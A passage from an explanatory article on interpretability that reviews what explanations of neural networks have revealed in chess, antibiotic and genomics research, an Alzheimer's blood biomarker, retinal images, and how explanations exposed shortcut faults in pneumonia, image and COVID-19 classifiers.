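Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The dot product measures how strongly the activity expresses the concept. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, and making it small forces most of them to zero, so *v* is sparse. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. As printed, the formula also allows a vector of zeros, so a usable version needs a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality.

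Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity has only three values. After one move, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and a rejected line gives (2, 1, 3). After two moves, they give (4, 6, 5) and (3, 3, 2). The direction (0, 1, 0) separates the lines both times, since 5 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 3. The direction (0, 0, −1) separates them after the first move but fails after the second.

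The activity in the layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 values. With so many values and relatively few comparisons, some direction will nearly always fit them, even if it means nothing outside the position it came from. They reduced this risk by comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones, some of which branch off from it later.

The researchers also tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. Vectors for standard strategic themes passed 92% of comparisons on held-out positions, and vectors for concepts from the chess program Stockfish passed 76%. When they pushed AlphaZero's activity along the vector for a strategic theme, it solved more of the puzzles that required that theme, and the vectors that had done best on held-out positions produced the largest gains. This suggests that the network uses those vectors, but the themes were already known, so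 the result is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular new concept.

Schut and colleagues next tested whether another network could learn from each new candidate, and this teachability filter removed 97.6% of them. For each candidate, they collected positions that express it strongly. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less.

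A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector twice, first by combining basic directions from the network's activity on human games, then by combining directions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error regardless of how many directions they used. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both. A concept that grandmasters know but seldom use could still pass the novelty filter.

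### Teaching four grandmasters

The last test examined whether top human players could learn the surviving concepts. Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first looked for the best move in each puzzle without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, including the lines it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They were never given a verbal description of any concept, so the concept vectors were used only to choose the puzzles.

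| Grandmaster | Before | After | Correct answers implied | Puzzles shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 | 48 |

The totals of 36 and 48 puzzles include the study stage, so each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 answers, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference that large only a few times in a hundred.

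But the two tests used different puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. If the later puzzles were easier, scores would have risen without any learning. The grandmasters might also have learned something more general from the solutions, such as that AlphaZero often rejects the natural move. To test this, a control group could have spent the time between the two tests studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues made that comparison for the student network, but the main text of their 2023 paper describes no control group for the grandmasters. Swapping the early and late puzzles for half the players would have controlled for any difference in difficulty.

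A "correct" answer also meant only that the player chose AlphaZero's move. Since AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, its move is probably good, but another move may be as good, or easier for a human to follow up. The scoring may have understated what the players learned, because in the final stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. It could also overstate their understanding. In one puzzle before the lessons, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move but missed the queen manoeuvre that was part of the plan.

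That puzzle belonged to a concept that the grandmaster apparently failed to learn. The concept involves giving up material to gain space. After the lessons, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move in another position with the same concept but rejected it, expecting a reply that AlphaZero rated as weak. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players give more weight to principles such as keeping the king safe, and that this concept may take more examples to learn.

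Schut and colleagues' most successful example is a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. One grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero plays a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's position, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. Schut and colleagues accept that provoking a weakness like this is an old idea, and say the possible novelty is a queen sacrifice that the weakness allows several moves later.

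In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger doubts that this shows a gap in knowledge, arguing that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. The grandmasters may therefore have failed the early puzzles because they cannot calculate as far as AlphaZero. This can't easily explain why they improved, since a few puzzles don't change anyone's ability to calculate much. But the blogger's argument does weaken the claim that the concepts were new to the grandmasters, who also solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching.

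Schut and colleagues make a more modest claim in the published version of the study. In 2023, they wrote that they had validated their hypothesis that *M − H*, the knowledge that only machines have, exists and that people can learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study "preliminary", acknowledge its small scale and describe the result as a proof of concept. They now say the improvement suggests that the concepts lie "at the frontier of human understanding".

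## What have explanations revealed in biology and medicine?

A claim about living things is harder to check than one about knots or chess, because it needs a test on cells, animals or patients. Such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have tested some insights far more thoroughly than others. Biological data also contain traces of the instruments and chemicals used to produce them, and a network can learn those traces along with the biology.

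### A class of antibiotics

The most thoroughly tested insight concerns antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues looked for compounds that stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and bloodstream infections. They tested 39,312 compounds on the bacterium and on human cells, and used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks predicted antibiotic activity and toxicity for 12,076,365 compounds.

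The researchers used a search procedure to find which part of a molecule was responsible for its high score. The procedure removes atoms and bonds, runs what is left through the network, and looks for a small fragment that still scores highly, which the researchers call a rationale. Compounds that share a rationale may belong to one structural class, a family of molecules built around the same core. A rationale is more useful to a chemist than a heatmap because the chemist can buy or make other molecules that contain it.

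The networks learned from whole compounds, so their predictions for fragments may be wrong, and only laboratory tests could show whether the rationales were valid. The researchers tested 283 compounds, and active ones were more common in the classes that the rationales had suggested. One class worked against MRSA (strains of *S. aureus* that resist methicillin and related drugs) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. In mice with infected skin or thigh muscle, two compounds from this class reduced the number of MRSA bacteria about tenfold.

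The rationales did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that they disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to make energy-storing molecules. Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that Collins's laboratory found in 2020, appears to work in a similar way, so the compounds' method of attack is probably not new, although their chemical structure is. The laboratory also found halicin with a neural network, but without explaining the network's predictions, so explanation is not necessary for finding a single compound. Here, explanation helped by pointing to a family of compounds, which gives chemists related molecules to improve.

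The compounds are still far from being medicines. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, estimate that about 90% of candidate drugs fail in preclinical work or the first phase of human trials. Wong and Collins also have a financial interest in the approach. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Wong co-founded Integrated Biosciences and that Collins is the founding chair of its scientific advisory board.

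### How proteins cooperate on DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help to switch genes on or off. Each one recognises a motif, a short sequence of bases, the chemical letters of DNA. A motif may occur at a huge number of places in the genome, but the protein attaches to only some of them. Biologists have long suspected that neighbouring motifs, and the distances between them, determine where it attaches.

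Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, measured where four transcription factors attach to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They trained a network, BPNet, to predict these measurements from 1,000-base stretches of DNA. On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as accurately as a repeat experiment did. It was worse at predicting total binding in a region, where its correlation with the measurements was 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments.

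The researchers used attribution to score each base, then grouped similar high-scoring stretches into motifs. To study how two motifs affect each other, they ran simulated experiments on the network. They inserted motif A into random DNA and recorded the predicted height of the binding peak, h_A. They then added motif B at a distance *d*, recorded the new height h_AB, and calculated

effect of B on A at distance d = h_AB / h_A

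For example, if the peak rises from 10 units to 15, the ratio is 1.5, and the network predicts that B helps the protein attach at A.

For the transcription factor Nanog, this ratio rose and fell with distance, peaking about every 10.5 bases. The DNA double helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so motifs at these distances lie on the same side of the molecule. The network also predicted that a motif for another factor, Sox2, helps Nanog attach, but that a Nanog motif does not help Sox2 attach.

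Nobody had found Nanog's spacing pattern before, although the evidence was already in the genome. Once Avsec and colleagues knew what to look for, they saw it in the distances between Nanog motifs and in the original binding measurements. It also appeared in five networks trained on different parts of the data. *MEPP* used a different method to detect relationships between motifs, and found a period of about 10 bases between Sox2 and Nanog motifs in a separate type of binding data. That makes it unlikely that BPNet or its explanation method created the pattern.

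Counting the most frequent distances between pairs of motifs would have been misleading, because 83% of them came from the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. The motifs in these copies are a fixed distance apart because the copies share an ancestor, so their spacing doesn't show that the proteins cooperate.

Avsec and colleagues then edited the genome of living cells, changing two bases in one region to destroy either a Sox2 motif or a Nanog motif. They used three independently produced cell lines for each change. Destroying the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from that site and reduced Nanog binding nearby. Destroying the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding but left Sox2 almost unaffected. Both results matched the predictions.

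The edits are good evidence that Sox2 helps Nanog bind and not the reverse, at least in that region. They are weaker evidence for the 10.5-base rule, because the researchers removed motifs without changing the distance between them. A more direct test would move one motif by about five bases, half a turn of the helix, and check whether Nanog binding falls.

### Separating the biology from the measurement

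Many experiments cut DNA with an enzyme and record where the cuts fall. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, so a network that predicts the cuts learns the enzyme's preferences as well as the biology. A faithful attribution highlights both. *ChromBPNet* demonstrates this with BPNet and the enzyme DNase I. Many of the bases that explained the predicted pattern of cuts merely resembled the enzyme's preferred sequences.

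ChromBPNet deals with the problem by training two networks. The first learns from regions of tightly packed DNA, where the cuts reflect little besides the enzyme's preferences. The researchers then fix its parameters and train a second network to predict whatever the first can't. This approach is difficult to apply to MNase, an enzyme biologists use to map nucleosomes, the protein spools around which cells wrap their DNA. MNase digests the exposed DNA between the spools and leaves fragments whose ends show where each spool was. But it cuts more readily at sequences rich in the bases A and T, which also affect where nucleosomes form.

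*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects with a new attribution method, PISA. Most methods give each base one score for its effect on the whole output. PISA calculates a separate Shapley value, P(i→j), for the effect of each input base *i* on the prediction at each position *j*.

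A base that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both ends of the fragment equally. The enzyme's preference depends only on bases close to the cut, and the two ends are about 150 bases apart. So for a base *i* near the left end,

enzyme's share = P(i→left end) − P(i→right end)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base near the left end adds 0.9 to the prediction at that end and 0.2 to the prediction at the right end. The base is too far from the right end to affect how the enzyme cuts there, so the 0.2 must come from the nucleosome. The nucleosome also contributes 0.2 at the left end, and the enzyme accounts for the other 0.7.

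Because Shapley values add up to the output, the researchers could sum the enzyme's shares to estimate its preferences across the genome. They trained one network on this estimate and a second on the remainder, as in ChromBPNet. The assumption of equal effects at both ends fails for partial nucleosomes, but keeping only regions with nucleosomes of uniform size did not change the first network's performance.

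The uncorrected network had learned so many of the enzyme's preferences that the researchers found it hard to pick out the real motifs. After the correction, the main motifs in yeast were ones that biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes, which was a useful check on the method but not a discovery. The new result was a map of the weaker motifs, including 12,791 runs of the base A, which a conventional search could not find without also returning many false matches.

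The researchers also simulated inserting a strong motif at every position in the yeast genome. At 4,498 places, which they call barriers, the motif's effect on nearby nucleosomes switched from one side to the other. More than half of these barriers lie within 100 bases of a boundary between folded sections of DNA, as mapped by a separate laboratory technique, Micro-C. Several runs of A together can apparently form a barrier, but nobody knows how.

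PISA can also find effects that cancel out in an ordinary attribution. In fruit fly embryos, a repeated CA sequence makes DNA less accessible at its centre and more accessible on either side. These effects nearly cancel, so in one region the ordinary attribution for total accessibility showed nothing at the repeat. Simulated mutations of 712 such repeats flattened both the central dip in accessibility and the rises beside it, but barely changed the total. This supports the explanation of the network, but the simulation did not test the effect in flies.

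McAnany and colleagues tested the nucleosome network in yeast. They used it to design small sets of mutations that would alter the nucleosomes near the gene PHO5, then made the changes in living cells. Two of the three designs moved a nucleosome as predicted. In the third, the network wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. In one successful design, two of the three mutations created a motif for Abf1, a protein already known to position nucleosomes. The experiment shows that the network can make useful predictions about DNA it has never seen, but it doesn't test the newer claim about barriers.

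McAnany and colleagues also warn that PISA finds sequence rules but does not identify the proteins or mechanisms behind them. In fruit flies, for example, the network learned that a motif for the protein Zelda is associated with a chemical mark on nearby nucleosomes. Zelda may recruit the enzyme that adds the mark, or it may open up the DNA, making the mark more likely.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

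The evidence is much thinner for a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood, reported in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026). Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of models, and its partner in the project, Prima Mente, built the model they studied, so both companies benefit if the result looks impressive.

The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and learned from human DNA sequences. Some came from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The training data also included methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that helps control genes. Prima Mente added a classifier that takes Pleiades's internal activity for many fragments from one person and predicts whether that person has Alzheimer's. Prima Mente trained the classifier on data from 81 people in an Oxford University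 study, about half of whom had a diagnosis, and matched the two groups for age and sex.

Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. Because probes can't show which information a model uses, Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to see which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

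This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically studied them in Alzheimer's. Goodfire also found that Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve whose bends seem to line up with the amount of DNA around a nucleosome. This result is hard to interpret because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 bases as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

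To test the idea outside Pleiades, Goodfire built a proxy model. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It then drew 100 random samples, with repeats, from the 81 people and kept the measures that it selected in at least 90 samples. The 11 that remained became the inputs to a logistic regression, a simple formula that estimates a probability from a weighted sum.

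Repeated sampling makes the choice of measures more stable, but it can't remove a chance pattern in the original 81 people. Even if none of the 2,478 measures were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that machine learning often finds answers that hold only in one small group of patients. The important test was therefore on 25 people from a different study, OPTIMA. Goodfire repeated the procedure for methylation and estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

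| Inputs to the simple model | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other signals. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it. A 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, and the intervals here include a true AUROC of 0.60 for fragment length and 0.75 for methylation.

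The intervals are wide because there were only 25 people. The AUROC is based on comparing every patient's score with every healthy person's. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 such pairs, and each patient would appear in 13 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would then lower the AUROC by 0.08.

One signal may be better than another even if their intervals overlap, so the comparison should use an interval for the difference between them. If the two results were independent, the reported intervals would imply that the 0.23 gap has an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. Both models scored the same 25 people, so a paired calculation might give a narrower interval, but Goodfire doesn't report one. The increase from 0.78 to 0.84 when the model used all three signals is also well within the uncertainty.

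Even a clear difference would not show why fragment length predicts the diagnosis. Goodfire says it may reflect the disease or correlate with a confounder in how the data were collected. For example, if blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that handled patients' samples differently from healthy people's could create a difference in length unrelated to Alzheimer's. Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing absolute values. Testing on a second study also helps, unless both studies have the same problem, which is possible because OPTIMA is also an Oxford project.

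The simple model did no better than guessing on a Parkinson's disease dataset, with an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but the result would look the same if the model simply failed on data from another source. Testing the model on a larger group of Alzheimer's patients from other hospitals would help distinguish these explanations, and Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was underway. Until there are results, fragment length is a hypothesis that seems worth testing, which is also how Goodfire describes the purpose of the work.

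### Features in protein models

Researchers who study protein models can check an explanation more easily, by comparing it with databases of known proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids in a very large number of sequences. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of one such model, ESM-2. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched known biological labels, such as the places where a protein binds other molecules, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the network's individual units in a layer matched a label.

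Those matches show that the model has learned things biologists already know. The features are more interesting when they disagree with a database. One feature in *InterPLM* responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein that lacked that label in the database Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, indicated that the protein does contain the pattern. Correcting the record was a real but modest use of an explanation, because the knowledge needed for the correction already existed.

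In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025), Onkar Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues at MIT also linked features to known protein families and functions. Related proteins tend to have both similar sequences and similar functions, so a feature that seems to represent a function may only represent the family. Researchers could test this by finding unrelated proteins on which the feature is active and measuring in a laboratory whether they have the function. Both studies rely mainly on comparisons with existing knowledge, so they are better evidence that sparse autoencoders find meaningful features than that the features reveal new biology.

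### Sex in photographs of the retina

A network revealed something new about the retina, but attempts to explain how it did so have largely failed. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the fundus, the back of the eye, and it predicted a person's sex with an AUROC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors can't do this better than chance. The network's accuracy on new photographs was enough to show, without an explanation, that fundus photographs contain information about sex.

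People wanted to know which features the network had used. According to *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, the important factors could not be identified, even with heatmaps. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the original result. It was therefore also unclear at the time how far to trust it.

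Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) provided support a year later in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to the summary in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, they trained a network on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93. Its accuracy was 86.5%, but fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The signal is therefore present outside UK Biobank, although the network probably also learned something peculiar to that study's photographs or participants.

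The network of Korot and colleagues relied heavily on the area around the fovea, the small pit that provides the sharpest vision. Munk and colleagues found that the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was important. Both findings could be correct, since different networks can use different evidence. But a doctor cannot learn from either finding whether to look for a difference in colour, shape or the pattern of the blood vessels.

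Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues in Japan made more progress by starting with features that people can measure. For the 2020 paper that prompted the letter from Dieck and colleagues, they photographed the eyes of 112 healthy volunteers and measured the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the angles of the main blood vessels. A logistic regression on these measurements distinguished men from women with an AUROC of about 0.78. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people can describe at least part of the difference.

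Researchers later used colour measurements to create a "fundus sex index", a number that places a photograph on a scale from typically male to typically female. Studies of residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima have since examined whether the index is related to height, eye length and, in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the three health risks in its title. The index has given researchers a new quantity to study, but it doesn't explain the 2018 network, because people chose the measurements themselves. Someone would have to alter the colours in a photograph and see whether the network's prediction changes to find out whether it uses the same features.

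## How do explanations help to find and repair faults in classifiers?

Explanations are also used to find and repair faults in classifiers. They have exposed some serious faults, but removing a fault has proved much harder than finding it.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that this was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana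 adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

The rule was dangerous because the hospitals wanted to use it to guide treatment. If doctors sent asthmatics home because they usually survive, those patients would lose the treatment that kept them alive. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The model predicts what will happen under the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor has to decide what care to give.

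The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered them too risky for patients. They knew how to deal with asthma, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they couldn't read the networks to check for similar patterns in other groups, such as pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma directly.

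Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one of 46 features, such as age or heart rate, adds to the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for one of ten pairs of features. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy on this problem, although all the scores were close.

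The new model also gave asthma a negative score. An expert can repair the model by deleting that term or making it positive. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If asthma contributed −0.3 (an invented number), an otherwise average asthmatic would have a risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term restores 10%, and changing it to +0.3 gives 13%. The expert can't determine the right value from the records, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

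The curves also exposed faults that nobody had suspected. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s networks had also learned the chest pain pattern. The researchers had missed it because their rule-learning method happened to produce no rule about chest pain.

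Caruana and colleagues do not report the edited model's accuracy, and a held-out test on the same records would not measure it fairly. The asthmatics in the test set also received intensive care, so a correct edit would make the model's predictions for them look worse.

### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

An image classifier has no curve for each feature that an expert could inspect. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used attribution instead. They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small patterns of edges in different parts of the image. Both recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of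 81.6% and 80.5%. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain a horse above the rest.)

The researchers explained individual decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the earlier rooster example. For the neural network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of these photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network barely reacted. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

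Machine learning researchers call this a Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people asking the questions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The Fisher vector classifier's average precision was about 80% for horses but 42% to 60% for birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep, which hinted that something was wrong. But many people had used this benchmark for years without finding the tag, and they could not have worked out where to look from a suspicious score alone.

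Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method, SpRAy, that sorts them into groups. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and record the strength of each link in a table *W*.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where *D* lists the total strength of each heatmap's links, and use them to estimate the number of groups.

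If the heatmaps form completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. For example, if four heatmaps have links of strength 1 between the first two and between the last two, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Two eigenvalues are close to zero and a large gap separates them from the others, so the method still finds two groups.

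For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the Fisher vector classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it relied on the tag. A person had to examine only these four groups.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network. To make photographs square, the engineers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, which is good evidence that sorting explanations can reveal more than reading them individually.

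SpRAy works best when a shortcut produces a similar pattern in many heatmaps. The copyright tag was nearly always in the same corner, but the heatmaps for a shortcut that changes position or covers the whole image might not form a group. A person also has to recognise that a group represents a fault, which is harder when the shortcut is less familiar than a copyright tag.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the data source

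The COVID-19 detectors described earlier had a more serious version of the same fault. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint of their 2021 paper, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied how other researchers had assembled training data. All 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection taken mainly from figures in scientific papers, and all 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

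The networks had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources as their training data, but DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals. Simpler networks failed in the same way. The drop remained when the researchers counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in how the collections defined a positive case don't explain the drop.

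In one of the marker swaps described earlier, the network's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to almost 50%, and only 4 of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised it more. The marker clearly mattered, but the estimate for the positive X-ray stayed near 99%, so the network also had other evidence. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image also raised the score, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

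DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and vice versa. This network changed the markers and image borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease. The COVID-19 detectors usually changed their answers for the redrawn images. This method can show a difference in texture or brightness that a heatmap would only locate.

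Testing a detector at another hospital can miss a shortcut that is present at both hospitals. For example, the networks could learn to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and this ability carried over to new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, using sex would improve a detector's score at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore think less than half of the detectors' original performance came from signs of disease.

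*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) raises the same concern about a comparison of 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 of patients who had other kinds of pneumonia. All the images in the second group were taken before the pandemic, so a network could have learned to recognise changes in equipment or image processing. The harm was probably limited, since DeGrave says in a 2021 article by the Allen School, the researchers' department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". In the same article, Janizek says that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

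Heatmaps might also warn doctors about individual errors. To be useful, they would have to do better than simpler warnings, such as a score close to the decision threshold. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) is designed to make this comparison. It trains two classifiers on American X-rays and applies them to images from Stanford and Hanoi. For each decision, it records the distance from the threshold, how much the output changes when the image is slightly altered, and how strongly the heatmap concentrates on the relevant anatomy.

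### Changing the data

The most direct repair is to remove the shortcut from the training images, by covering every marker or cropping the edges, and retrain the classifier. This works only if engineers can find the shortcut in each image and remove it without losing signs of disease.

Another option is to rebalance the data. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a marker appears on 90% of pneumonia X-rays and 10% of healthy ones. A collection of 1,000 images then has these four groups:

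| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 |

If engineers count each image in the two small groups nine times during training, all four groups have equal weight, and the accuracy of a network that uses only the marker falls from 90% to 50%. The marker no longer helps reduce the error, so the network has to learn something else. The explanation identifies the marker as the feature to balance, although some methods rebalance data without an explanation.

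Rebalancing relies heavily on the 100 images in the small groups. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, as in the first COVID-19 data set, those groups are empty, so there are no images to count more often. DeGrave and colleagues note that the same problem rules out a popular way of training networks to ignore the source. Such a network would also have to ignore the diagnosis, because the two match perfectly.

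Better data collection can help if it is done carefully. DeGrave and colleagues built a second training set from positive and negative X-rays taken in the same Spanish region and published by the same research team. They expected fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did much worse on images from other sources. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. A safer design would take both kinds of image from every hospital, over the same period and with the same equipment.

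### Penalising the wrong explanation

Engineers can also use explanations during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the parts of each input that should not matter, then train the network to minimise

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

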